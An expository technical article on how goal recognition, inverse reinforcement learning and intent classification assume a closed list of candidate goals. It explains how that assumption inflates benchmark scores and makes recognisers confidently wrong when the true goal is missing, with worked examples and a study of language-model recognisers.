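# Closed goal sets and open-ended goal spaces in evaluations of preference inference

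## How systems infer goals, and where the list of goals enters

Preference inference means working out what a person or other agent wants from evidence such as actions, demonstrations or written messages. An assistive robot does it when it works out which cup its user is reaching for, and a bank's chat assistant does it when it sorts a customer's question. Most such systems choose from a set of hypotheses that a designer supplied beforehand, and the usual tests guarantee that the set includes the right answer.

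A system's *goal set* is the finite list of goals it can choose from. A *closed-set evaluation* tests the system only on cases whose true goal is in that set. Outside the laboratory, people's goals come from an *open-ended goal space*, which is too large to list, and some people will have an *out-of-set goal*, one that is not on the system's list.

### Three tasks

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from a partial record of its actions. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. An observer sees the first few steps and has to name the destination. Plan recognition, an older and closely related task, also involves inferring the sequence of steps the person intends to take to get there.

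Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. A reward function assigns each state or action a number according to how much the demonstrator values it. From a month of one person's walks, an IRL method might infer that the walker dislikes every minute on foot and dislikes turning corners even more. A robot could then use that reward function to plan a walk in another town, which it could not do with only a label such as "grocery".

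Intent classification works on text. A bank might define three intents for its assistant: check a balance, transfer money, and report a lost card. Given the message "my card has gone missing", the classifier should return the label for a lost card.

### The clause in the definition

Planning-based work on goal recognition mostly shares one formal definition. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, write the problem as a tuple:

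T = ⟨Ξ, I, G, O⟩

Here Ξ is the planning domain (the facts that can hold and the actions that change them), I is the initial state, G is the set of possible goals and O is the sequence of observed actions. The definition requires G to include the agent's true, hidden goal G\* (G\* ∈ G). Pereira and colleagues also define a solution as a nonempty subset of G, so a system cannot answer "none of these".

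In their example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom, and the candidates are RED, BED and SAD. The observer sees the agent lift D off B and put it down, lift E off A and stack it on D, then pick up R and stack it on E. The word is plainly RED. Without the last action the answer is less obvious, and the field set out to study that kind of ambiguity.

Now suppose that the agent is spelling BAD. It lifts D off B, puts D down, lifts E off A, puts E down, picks up A and stacks A on D. A shortest plan for SAD begins with the same six actions, so a recogniser with the three-word list will answer SAD, which is the best answer that list allows on the evidence so far. Then the agent picks up B and puts it on top, a move that no listed word requires. Because BAD is not on the list, G\* ∈ G is false. The episode therefore does not meet the definition of a goal recognition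 problem, and the definition does not specify what a recogniser should do.

### Bayes' rule over a list

A recogniser's behaviour depends on the calculation it uses. The dominant approach is Bayesian inverse planning, which *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed as a model of how people interpret one another's actions. A planner takes a goal and produces actions, and inverse planning uses the same model to infer the goal from the actions. It needs a prior P(g), the probability of each goal before any evidence, and a likelihood P(O | g), the probability of the observed actions O if the agent were pursuing g.

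The likelihood usually comes from a Boltzmann choice model. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) has a version for single actions. Leaving out the agent's uncertainty about the world, it reads:

P(a | g) = exp(−β·C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β·C(a′, g)), summing over every available action a′

C(a, g) is the estimated cost of the best plan for g that begins with action a. The parameter β controls how reliably the agent chooses the action with the lowest cost. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the lowest-cost action approaches 1. Designers often fix β in advance. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), which describes a system that helps a person steer a cursor, set β = 10 by calibrating on 1,968 cursor trajectories with known goals. Other methods estimate β from each person's behaviour, and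 a low estimate can indicate that the true goal is missing from the list.

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), apply the same idea to whole plans. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in order, and the cheapest plan that does not. Write Δ for the extra cost of containing them. Then:

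P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β·Δ))

Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a posterior, the probability of each goal given the evidence:

P(g | O) = P(O | g)·P(g) / Σ P(O | g′)·P(g′), summing over every g′ in the goal set

The choice model sums over actions, and a planning domain lists every action the agent can take. The posterior instead sums over goals, and nothing in the domain guarantees that the list of goals is complete. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one, even if all of them fit the observed behavior badly.

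The example of the agent spelling BAD shows how much this matters. In this example, β = 1, the priors are equal, every block except D and E starts on the table, and the observer sees all eight actions.

| Word | Cheapest plan with the observations | Cheapest plan without them | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior, three words listed | Posterior, BAD added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 14 actions | 6 actions | 8 | 0.0003 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
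| BED | 14 actions | 6 actions | 8 | 0.0003 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| SAD | 12 actions | 8 actions | 4 | 0.018 | 96.4% | 3.5% |
| BAD | 8 actions | 8 actions | 0 | 0.5 | not listed | 96.4% |

With three words on the list, the recogniser gives SAD a probability of 96.4%. When the true word, BAD, is added, it gives BAD 96.4%. A user who sees only the top posterior cannot tell the wrong answer from the right one. The likelihoods do differ, at 0.018 for SAD and 0.5 for BAD, but normalising the posterior removes that difference. Statisticians call the first case misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis available to the system describes the person correctly.

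An earlier rule would have worked better in this case. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observations. No optimal plan for RED, BED or SAD puts B on A, so their rule would have returned an empty set. But it also returned an empty set whenever an agent with a listed goal took a detour. Their 2010 paper opens with an example on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. The agent reaches destination E by a path that is not a shortest path to any of the six, so the 2009 rule discards them all. The probabilistic method ranks them and settles on E. This was a real improvement, but it meant the method could no longer return an empty set.

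Methods that don't use explicit probabilities can still depend on the list. Elhadad and colleagues train one imitation policy per candidate goal and return the goal whose policy best matches the observed trajectory, so the method always returns a goal from the list. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) put the list into a prompt. They ask the model to score each candidate between 0 and 1, require the scores to sum to one, and select the goal or goals with the highest score. A language model could presumably generate a goal outside the list, but the output format doesn't allow it.

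### Features, weights and labels

IRL seems at first to escape all this, since it has no list of goals. What it usually has is a list of features, measurable properties of a situation that a designer thinks people might care about, and a weight for each:

R(s) = w₁·f₁(s) + w₂·f₂(s) + … + wₖ·fₖ(s)

The system learns by finding weights that make the demonstrations look sensible. Because the weights are real numbers, there are infinitely many candidate reward functions, but the space is still closed.

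The walker from the first example can reach the grocery by two equally long routes, east then north or north then east, and always goes north first because that way leads through a park. If the designer chose only two features, minutes walked and corners turned, every possible pair of weights gives both routes the same reward, because they take the same time and each turns one corner. The Boltzmann model then gives them the same probability, whatever the value of β. Even a year of observed walks through the park would not reveal that the person likes parks, because no point in this infinite space of weights represents that preference. A feature missing from the formula has the same effect as a word missing from the list.

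Some work combines the two tasks. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) treats each goal as the index of a reward function, so recognising the goal also recovers the reward. As before, coverage depends on which goals can serve as an index.

In intent classification, the label set serves as the goal set. A standard classifier computes a score for each label, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which is the Boltzmann formula with labels in place of actions. If a customer asks the bank's assistant "can I open an account for my daughter?", the probabilities of the three intents still sum to one, even though none of the intents matches. Researchers call such a message an out-of-scope query. The practical difference from the blocks example is that everyone who deploys a chat assistant meets these queries almost at once, whereas a planning benchmark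 can go for years without producing an out-of-set goal.

### Where the assumption came from

This field used closed lists of goals before it used Bayesian methods. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, credit a 1986 article by Henry Kautz and James Allen with framing the discussion ever since. Kautz and Allen gave the recogniser a plan library, which is a hierarchy with top-level goals at the roots and observable actions at the leaves. The recogniser's task was to find the smallest set of top-level goals that accounts for every observed action. Goldman and colleagues illustrate this with a space station example in which the library holds three goals: increase the available power, raise the oxygen level and raise the temperature. An operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B. The recogniser's answer is "power or oxygen", because both actions occur in plans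 for each of those goals. If the operator then checks the temperature, no single goal accounts for all three actions, so the recogniser has to infer two goals.

That reasoning is sound only if the library is complete. Kautz and Allen ensured completeness through circumscription, a logical technique that in effect considers only worlds where the library leaves nothing out. This is a form of the closed-world assumption used in databases, which treats anything not recorded as false. Goldman and colleagues relaxed the scheme slightly by letting an action count as done for its own sake, as when operators with nothing else to do glance at gauges, but the plan database still had to mark which actions qualified.

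Researchers knew they were assuming complete planning knowledge. A 1988 abstract, *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces*, lists such knowledge, common to all agents, among the field's simplifying assumptions. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990), a thesis that aimed to drop the assumption, describes the limits of systems that depend on stored plans: "Faced with a novel plan, these systems simply fail."

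In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the plan library with a domain theory, which describes what each action requires and changes, and used a planner to work out how an agent might reach each goal. Albrecht and Stone's 2018 survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, notes that libraries are tedious to write and that an agent may follow a plan that the library cannot construct. With a planner, a recogniser could follow plans that nobody had written down, but it still could not recognise a goal missing from the set it was given as input. *Domain Independent Goal Recognition*, another planning-based treatment, points out that Ramírez and Geffner assume a small set of possible goal states "supplied explicitly".

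Computation was one good reason to keep a closed list of goals. The 2010 method runs a planner twice per goal, so a blocks problem with 20 candidate words means 40 planning problems. With half of the agent's actions visible, a fast approximate planner finished all 40 in about 43 seconds on average, while an optimal planner needed over 1,400 seconds. With an unbounded list, the method would never finish. Continuous spaces pose a different difficulty. In the 2025 paper on contrastive goal inference, every goal needs a normalising term over all possible trajectories. The paper reports that this term is hard to estimate and trains an approximate posterior instead.

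The other reason is that answers can be graded without judgement. To make a test problem, Ramírez and Geffner took a goal from the set, computed a plan for it, kept between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions and hid the goal. They then counted how often the hidden goal was among the recogniser's top-ranked goals, and how many goals shared the top rank. This procedure also guarantees that the data satisfy the membership clause, because every hidden goal is drawn from the set.

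### The assumption in current work

Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, remark that their definition "bakes" in the assumption that the hypotheses include a goal that explains the observations. Most authors put this assumption in their notation without comment, and papers from 2026 do so across very different methods. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) aims to make benchmarks less dependent on the planner that generated them, but keeps the single correct hypothesis inside the set. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) makes the problem much harder by hiding which agents belong to which team, but each team's goal is still one element of a finite candidate set. Elhadad and colleagues call a closed, known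 set the standard formulation in much of the literature. They test with at most six goals and name goals outside the set as a next step.

The most recent and most flexible example is *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026), which uses the continuous motion of a pedestrian, vehicle or robot to infer its destination. The model takes each destination as a pair of coordinates, so an operator can change the list of candidates without retraining. However, *WoRD* explicitly assumes that the set of destinations is finite and known to the observer, and that the agent is heading for one of them.

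## Reading a score that was earned with a known goal set

A goal recogniser's accuracy depends partly on the list of candidate goals. A guess is more likely to be right when the list is short, and candidates that call for very different actions are easier to separate than similar ones. Many papers give full credit to an answer that names several goals if one of them is the true goal. A closed-set evaluation also leaves out every case in which the true goal is not on the list. All four factors can push a published score above the accuracy a user would see, and a reader can often estimate by how much.

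### A study of language models

The zero-shot study by Gusmão and colleagues is useful to examine closely because it reports how many goals each system returned. They tested whether language models, which have become fairly good at planning, can also recognise what another agent is planning. Each model received a formal description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, but no worked examples or extra training. The prompt stated that one of the listed goals was correct.

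The authors tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, two commercial OpenAI models, along with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. For comparison they ran the method of Pereira and colleagues, which relies on landmarks, the steps that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has seen. The problems came from four domains:

| Domain | What the agent does | Average goals listed | Average actions in a full plan | One random guess |
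|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Stacks lettered blocks | 20.3 | 14.5 | 5% |
| Campus | Carries out a student activity | 2.0 | 5.4 | 50% |
| Driverlog | Delivers packages by truck | 7.1 | 21.7 | 14% |
| Dock-Worker Robots | Moves containers with cranes | 7.3 | 51.9 | 14% |

The recognisers saw 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the agent's actions, with 429 problems at each partial level and 163 at full observation. More than half of the problems came from Blocks World, so averages over all four domains mostly reflect results in that domain.

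The study used Ramírez and Geffner's scoring rule, which counts an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for the highest score. The number of tied goals is called the *spread*. The study also reports precision, under which a correct answer earns 1 point divided by the number of goals returned and a wrong answer earns 0. For example, an answer that names four goals, including the true one, earns a quarter of a point.

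GPT-OSS was the most accurate of the language models. Its accuracy rose from 67.3% with a tenth of the actions to 96.9% with all of them, while the landmark method rose from 44.8% to 98.8%. GPT-5.4 went from 47.3% to 78.5%, and GPT-4o stayed between 32% and 45% throughout. Qwen never passed 25%, but it often returned nothing, so its score measures how well it followed an output format more than how well it recognised goals.

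### Chance, and credit for several answers

Suppose a recogniser picks s goals at random from a list of n. The chance that the true goal is among them is s/n. When it is, the precision is 1/s, so the expected precision is s/n × 1/s = 1/n. Returning more goals therefore raises a guesser's expected accuracy but leaves its expected precision unchanged.

In Campus, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 100% with only 10% of the actions visible, which meant a single action, but it returned an average of 1.9 of the 2 goals. Its precision was 53.3% over 15 problems, so it must have returned both goals in 14 of them and one goal in the other. Gusmão and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's perfect accuracy in Campus reflects world knowledge, which may be enough when the goals are few and the vocabulary is familiar. The accuracy at 10% is no evidence for that, because a program that always returned both goals would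 also have scored 100%. The result at full observation is much better evidence, because GPT-4o then named a single goal in 14 of the 15 problems and was right every time.

In Blocks World the lists are ten times as long, but the rule still matters. These are the results with 10% of the actions visible:

| Recogniser | Goals returned, of about 20 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a random set that size | Precision |
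|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 1.3 | 44.3% | 6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 6.6 | 63.1% | 33% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4 | 53.3% | 32% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 43.5% | 26% | 14.1% |

GPT-OSS scores 19 points higher than the landmark method on accuracy but 18 points lower on precision. GPT-5.4 scores 53%, but a random set of goals of the same size would score about 32%. A robot that acted on one of GPT-5.4's top goals, picked at random, would choose correctly about 12% of the time, compared with 5% if it guessed from the whole list.

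Some of this credit goes to answers with no useful content. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-4o saw the agent put down block D and gave every candidate goal the same score, explaining that none of them mentioned D, although several did. The answer still counted as correct because the true goal was necessarily among the tied candidates.

Accuracy can also hide an improvement. Gusmão and colleagues describe GPT-4o as failing to integrate evidence, because its accuracy hardly changes as more actions become visible. In Blocks World, it was 43.5% with the fewest actions visible and 41.3% with the most. But GPT-4o returned 5.3 goals at first and only 2.0 at the end, so the accuracy of a random set of the same size would have fallen from 26% to 10%. Precision rose from 14% to 26%. The model was using some of the evidence, though badly. But in Dock-Worker Robots, even after seeing entire plans of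 about 52 actions, it returned 1.9 of 7.3 goals and was right 25% of the time, about what chance would give.

Guessing explains very little of some high scores. For example, when GPT-OSS was given the full plan in Blocks World, it returned 1.4 goals on average, with 98.9% accuracy and 94.7% precision.

The number of goals a recogniser returns often depends on a setting. In *The More the Merrier*, Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2020) compared versions of the landmark method that differed in how close to the top score a goal had to be to be returned. With 10% of the actions visible, one version had an accuracy of 63.4% when it returned only the top-scoring goals and 88.7% when it also returned goals within a margin of the top score. It had no more information about the agent in the second case, but the average number of goals returned (the spread) rose from 1.6 to 3.4, and accuracy divided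 by spread fell from 40% to 26%.

*Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) uses a stricter rule, counting an answer as correct only if the true goal alone has the highest score. Under that rule, GPT-4o's result in Campus at 10% would be 1 out of 15, or 7%. The same answers score 100%, 53% or 7%, depending on the rule for ties.

The strict rule is also flawed, because a tie is sometimes the right answer. If the agent's first step leads equally well to two goals, a recogniser is correct to name both. Precision is a reasonable compromise. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, interpret it as the probability of picking the correct goal at random from the returned set, which is close to what a user cares about when a system has to act on one goal.

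Even these words can mean different things in different papers. The 2020 paper by Gusmão and colleagues divides average accuracy by average spread, whereas the 2026 study computes precision for each problem and then averages the results. For GPT-OSS in the table above, the older formula would give 9.6% instead of 20.2%, because a few very long answers greatly raise the average spread.

"Accuracy" also has a second meaning. Pereira and colleagues describe it as the fraction of problems in which the true goal is among those returned, but their formula also counts true negatives, the wrong goals that the recogniser correctly left out. If there are 20 candidates and the recogniser returns a single goal and it is wrong, the formula still gives it 90%, because it left out the 18 other wrong goals.

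### Distractors that are easy to tell apart

Two goal lists of the same length can differ in difficulty. Anschel and Keren tested *WoRD* in two simulated worlds with four destinations each, so random guessing would score 25% in both. The easier world had a single central obstacle, and paths to the different destinations separated early. The harder one had four scattered obstacles, which created two successive forks and kept the paths together for longer. *WoRD* picked the right destination at 82.4% of time steps in the easier world and 78.2% in the harder one. A neural network classifier trained on the same trajectories fell from 82.9% to 67.8%, so the two methods differed by about ten points in the harder world after differing by only half a point in the easier one.

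Anschel and Keren also ran a crude rule that uses only the agent's heading and its distance from each destination. It scored 55.6% in the easy world and 38.4% in the hard one. This is a more informative baseline than 25% because it shows how much of the task a system can do without modelling how agents move. *WoRD*'s accuracy fell from the easy world to the hard one, but its lead over the rule grew from 27 points to 40.

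The length of the goal list also affects the score, by an amount that depends on the extra goals and on the method. Anschel and Keren started with a list of two destinations and added irrelevant ones well away from the agent's path. *WoRD*'s accuracy was 93% with two candidates, 82% with four and 75% with eight. Some of the methods they compared it with ruled out off-path candidates entirely. For such a method, a list of eight is effectively a list of two, so comparing its score with a chance level of one in eight would make it look much better than it is.

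Extra goals in more plausible places make the task harder for a different reason. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) learns to place action sequences close together when they lead to the same goal, then chooses the candidate whose examples are nearest to the observed sequence. In a simulated parking task, its accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew. Shamir and Mirsky attribute this to longer lists being more likely to contain two goals that produce nearly the same behaviour. They add that even a perfect recogniser may not reach 100% when the visible actions fit several goals. A low score on a difficult list can therefore be close to the best possible score.

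A list of goals can also be easier for one method than for others. Wilken and colleagues noticed that in a commonly used collection of test problems, the candidates in any one problem almost always contain the same number of facts. This happens to hide a weakness in the original landmark method, which counts facts already true in the starting state as landmarks the agent has achieved. If ten such facts count towards each of two goals, and one goal needs 5 more landmarks while the other needs 20, the method scores the shorter goal at 10/15, or 67%, and the longer one at 10/30, or 33%, before the agent has moved. This bias mostly cancels out when the goals are of similar length.

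Wilken and colleagues built three new datasets with goals of varying length. The true goal was chosen at random in one, was the longest candidate in another and was the shortest in the third. Ignoring the starting facts improved precision on all three. For the version that scores goals by the plain share of landmarks achieved, precision improved most when the true goal was the longest, as expected from the arithmetic. The original lists had made it hard to see that counting the starting facts was a problem.

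### The cases a closed set leaves out

Better distractors and stricter scoring still leave the true goal on the list. The *out-of-set rate*, written q, is the share of real cases in which it is not there. *In-set accuracy* is accuracy on the remaining cases, and it is the only kind that a closed-set evaluation measures. A system that must always choose from its list gets every out-of-set case wrong, so:

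real accuracy = (1 − q) × in-set accuracy

If in-set accuracy is 90% and 20% of users have a goal that is not on the list (q = 0.2), real accuracy is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. Out of 100 users, the system is right about 72 of the 80 whose goal is listed. It is wrong about the other 8 and about all 20 whose goal is missing. A perfect recogniser with the same list would remove only 8 of those 28 errors. Reducing the other 20 requires extending the list or letting the system report that nothing on it fits.

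Every system that uses the same list loses the same proportion of its score. If one recogniser beats another by 90% to 80% on listed goals, it will still win at q = 0.2, by 72% to 64%. A closed-set evaluation can therefore rank such systems correctly while overstating how well all of them work. This makes the complaint that closed sets inflate performance less serious for the many papers whose main purpose is to show that one method is better than another.

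The ranking becomes unreliable when the lists differ. If a designer extends the list in the first example, q might fall from 0.2 to 0.05 while the extra candidates reduce in-set accuracy from 90% to 84%. Real accuracy would then rise from 72% to about 80%, but a closed-set evaluation of each version on its own list would show a drop of six points, and the designer might well go back to the worse system. In this example, the longer list improves real accuracy as long as in-set accuracy stays above 76%.

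The effects also combine. GPT-5.4 was 53% accurate in Blocks World with 10% of the actions visible. If it had to commit to one of its tied goals, it would be right about 12% of the time. If, in addition, one agent in five were building a word that was not on the list, its accuracy would fall to about 9%. The value of q here is only an illustration. Measuring it takes data on what real users want, which a benchmark built from a fixed list cannot supply.

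Qwen once selected a hypothesis that was not among the study's listed candidates, in a response full of confused reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues reasonably treat this as a failure, since the true goal was always on the list. But this also means an off-list answer can never be right, so a system that was good at proposing new goals would get no credit for it on this test.

### Two collections of problems

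The formula for real accuracy also assumes that people with listed goals behave like the agents in the test. That is a substantial assumption in planning-based goal recognition, where most of the evidence comes from a few sources. According to *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, virtually all recent approaches use either the problem set that Ramírez and Geffner released with their early papers or a larger collection that Pereira and Meneguzzi published in 2017.

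The older and newer problem sets overlap, so a method that does well on both has not passed two independent tests. Pereira and colleagues built the newer set by taking the six domains in the older one, adding larger problems to them, and generating problems for nine more domains. Gusmão and colleagues drew their four domains from this newer set, and Wilken and colleagues modified problems from it.

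The agents in these problems are also computer programs. Heuristic-search planners produced their action sequences, and these planners have biases, such as favouring certain detours or always choosing the same one of several equally good routes. The planner-bias study tested whether these biases affect goal recognition. For each problem in the older set, its authors used a different kind of planner, SymK, to generate five plans for the same goal. They removed some actions from each plan, ran the landmark method on what was left, and measured how consistently it recognised the goal across the five versions.

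With 10% of the actions visible, precision was 57% when the method needed to succeed on only one of the five versions and 13% when it had to succeed on all five. With half of the actions visible, the figures were 90% and 54%, and with the full plan they were 95% and 93%. So the landmark method handles unfamiliar plans well when the full plan is visible, but poorly when only a small part of it is.

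Some of that drop is built into the measure, since succeeding five times is always at least as hard as succeeding once. It is also unclear how much of the rest comes from the planner. The authors removed actions at random from each plan, so the five versions differed in both their routes and which actions remained. That second difference could matter a lot when only one action in ten is visible. Running the method on five random samples of a single plan would help separate the two causes. The results do show that success on one action sequence is weak evidence of success on another with the same goal, at least when observations are sparse.

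In the strictest condition with 10% of the actions visible, this paper reports 13% precision and 76% accuracy. Accuracy is much higher because it also counts as correct every wrong goal that the method left out.

### What a paper should disclose

A reader can interpret a closed-set score if the paper gives:

- the number of candidate goals in each problem, or at least the average for each domain, with the number of problems;
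- how the authors chose the wrong candidates, and the score of a simple rule that uses only surface cues;
- the rule for a correct answer, including what happens when goals tie or the system returns nothing;
- the average number of goals returned, and precision with its formula;
- who or what produced the observed actions, and how many different plans there were for each goal;
- whether the true goal was always on the list, and whether the system was told so;
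- an estimate of q for the intended use, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it.

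## What systems do when the true goal is missing

When the true goal is missing from a system's list, the damage depends on how confident the system is in the wrong goal it picks and on what it does next. Some systems are nearly certain of the wrong goal, while others hesitate. Some still act correctly because the goal they picked happens to require the same action as the true one.

### Why a posterior does not reveal a bad list

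Suppose a recogniser has two goals on its list, each with a prior of 0.5. The observed actions have a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ under the first goal and 10⁻⁹ under the second. Because the priors are equal, each goal's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of the two likelihoods, which gives 99.9% for the first goal and 0.1% for the second.

If the likelihoods were 0.9 and 0.0009 instead, the posteriors would be the same because the ratio between the likelihoods would still be 1,000 to 1, even though the first goal would now predict the behaviour almost perfectly. Only the sum that the system divides by would change, from about 0.0000005 to 0.45.

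A designer could make the system keep the sum and treat a low value as a warning, but the system would also need to compare that value with the likelihood of a typical sequence of the same length if the goal were correct. A long sequence of actions can have a low likelihood even under the true goal. For example, if an agent chooses between two equally good actions 20 times, any particular sequence has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶.

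Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve the problem, because the system assigns probabilities only to goals on the same list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about robots that learn from physical corrections. Even methods that maintain a full probability distribution use a push as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without testing whether any of them is. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep it further from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

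### More evidence can bring more confidence

A wrong belief often grows stronger as observations accumulate. For example, suppose a kitchen robot watches a person choose tea or coffee each morning. The person has whatever their partner is having, which is tea half the time. The robot has two hypotheses: the person mildly prefers tea and picks it 70% of the time, or strongly prefers tea and picks it 90% of the time.

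After tea on five of ten mornings, the odds in favour of the mild preference are (0.7⁵ × 0.3⁵) / (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵), or about 69 to 1, which gives a posterior of 98.6%. After tea on ten of twenty mornings, the posterior is 99.98%, so the robot is almost certain of a preference that the person does not have.

The mild preference wins because it is closer to the person's real behaviour, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

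D(p, pₖ) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y) / pₖ(y)), summing over every possible observation y

Here p(y) is the true probability of an observation and pₖ(y) is its probability under hypothesis k. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. In the example, it is 0.09 for the mild preference and 0.51 for the strong one. On average, each morning adds the difference, 0.42, to the logarithm of the odds, so the odds grow exponentially.

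This is an instance of a general result. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study where a posterior ends up as data accumulate under a wrong model, in 1966. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the version for a finite list of hypotheses. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that every hypothesis has a non-zero prior and a finite divergence from the truth, and that one hypothesis is strictly the closest. The posterior probability of that hypothesis then tends to 1, and those of the others tend to 0, whether or not the truth is on the list.

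*The Bayesian Way* calls this "a strong consistency guarantee". That is fair if the aim is to find the best available model. For someone relying on a goal recogniser, the same result means that more data will not correct the error.

The condition that one hypothesis is strictly the closest to the truth matters, but the robot can still become confident in a false hypothesis when two are tied. Suppose its hypotheses were instead that the person picks tea 70% of the time or coffee 70% of the time. Both are equally far from the truth, so the robot favours whichever drink is ahead. With 52 teas and 48 coffees, it is 97% confident that the person prefers tea. After 100 mornings, there is about a three-in-four chance that one drink leads by at least four.

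When a continuous space replaces the finite list, belief still gathers near the points closest to the truth among those the prior allows, as *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) use examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* to show that such results need further assumptions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the analysis to learners that follow a policy, where the closest hypothesis can depend on the mix of actions the learner has taken.

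These theorems apply best to repeated choices, like a year of breakfasts. The steps of a single plan are not independent draws from one distribution, so a late step can change which goal is most probable, but it does not always do so. In the earlier blocks example, the recogniser still assigned SAD a posterior of 96.4% after observing the agent finish spelling BAD.

### A test with the true destination removed

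Anschel and Keren tested how confident goal recognisers are when the agent's true destination is missing from their list of options. In a simulated world of 10 by 10 metres, an agent starts at the bottom and travels to one of two destinations at the top, with a round obstacle in between. The researchers deleted the true destination from the list in each episode, so the recogniser could choose only the other destination or one of two extra locations away from the agent's path. They ran 200 episodes, 100 for each deleted destination, and recorded the recognisers' beliefs at the final step.

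Since every available answer was wrong, the ideal response was to spread belief evenly, with 0.33 confidence in each of the three candidates. The table also gives entropy, which measures how spread out the belief is, from 0 for complete certainty to 1.10 for an even split between three candidates.

| Recogniser | Average confidence in the top candidate | Episodes with confidence of 0.9 or more | Entropy |
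|---|---|---|---|
| *WoRD* | 0.80 | 3% | 0.58 |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% | 0.45 |
| Heading-and-distance rule | 0.98 | 95% | 0.04 |
| OWR | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 |

OWR (Guo et al., 2025) runs a separate Kalman filter for each candidate goal. Each filter predicts the agent's next position, compares the prediction with the measurement and corrects its estimate. The predictions rely on reference paths that a hand-written model of the agent's motion generates in advance. Anschel and Keren say OWR is certain because the resulting likelihoods are almost all-or-nothing and OWR then renormalises them over the remaining candidates.

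A recogniser can be almost certain of a destination even when the path to it fits the observations very badly. Suppose a recogniser assumes normally distributed measurement errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. In all 50 observations, the agent is 50 centimetres from the reference path for one destination and 60 centimetres from the path for another. Leaving out a shared constant, the log-likelihoods are −½ × 50 × 5² = −625 and −½ × 50 × 6² = −900. The observations are therefore e²⁷⁵ times as likely under the first destination as under the second, and the first destination's posterior probability rounds to 100%.

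*WoRD* also normalises over the list, but for each candidate it generates possible paths using a model trained on example trajectories, which for this test came from the simulated world. It steers these paths towards the positions observed so far, so a path to the wrong destination can bend to follow much of the agent's motion, within the limits of the movement patterns the model has learned. The remaining misfits differ less between candidates than OWR's do, so *WoRD* lowers the probability of an implausible candidate without reducing it to zero.

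This is an advantage, but *WoRD* was still 80% confident in a wrong destination on average. Anschel and Keren write that no candidate receives "confident mass when none fits", which is true only if "confident" means something like 90%. A planner that acted at 75% would often act on a wrong goal. When both real destinations were listed, *WoRD*'s peak confidence over whole episodes averaged 91%, so a planner would have only a modest difference in confidence to tell the two cases apart. The particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the agent's state at once, had nearly the same average confidence as *WoRD* but passed 90% far more often.

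The test used a single simple layout. Anschel and Keren expect the direction of the results, but not their size, to carry over to their larger tests.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning can fail even when the true reward function is available to the system, because the system also needs a model of how people act on their preferences, and that model can be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in that model still leave a usable result. They considered an idealised learner with unlimited data and asked whether the inferred reward would have the same optimal policies as the true one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. They also applied a stricter standard, under which the two reward functions must rank all policies in the same order.

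If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, any departure from that model can lead to a wrong reward under either standard. The Boltzmann model, which allows for mistakes, is much more robust. With it, the learner recovers the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action more often than any other. If someone wants to stop smoking but smokes most evenings, the learner would wrongly infer that they prefer to smoke. The learner can recover the full ranking of policies only if the person follows the Boltzmann model, although it can have the wrong value of β.

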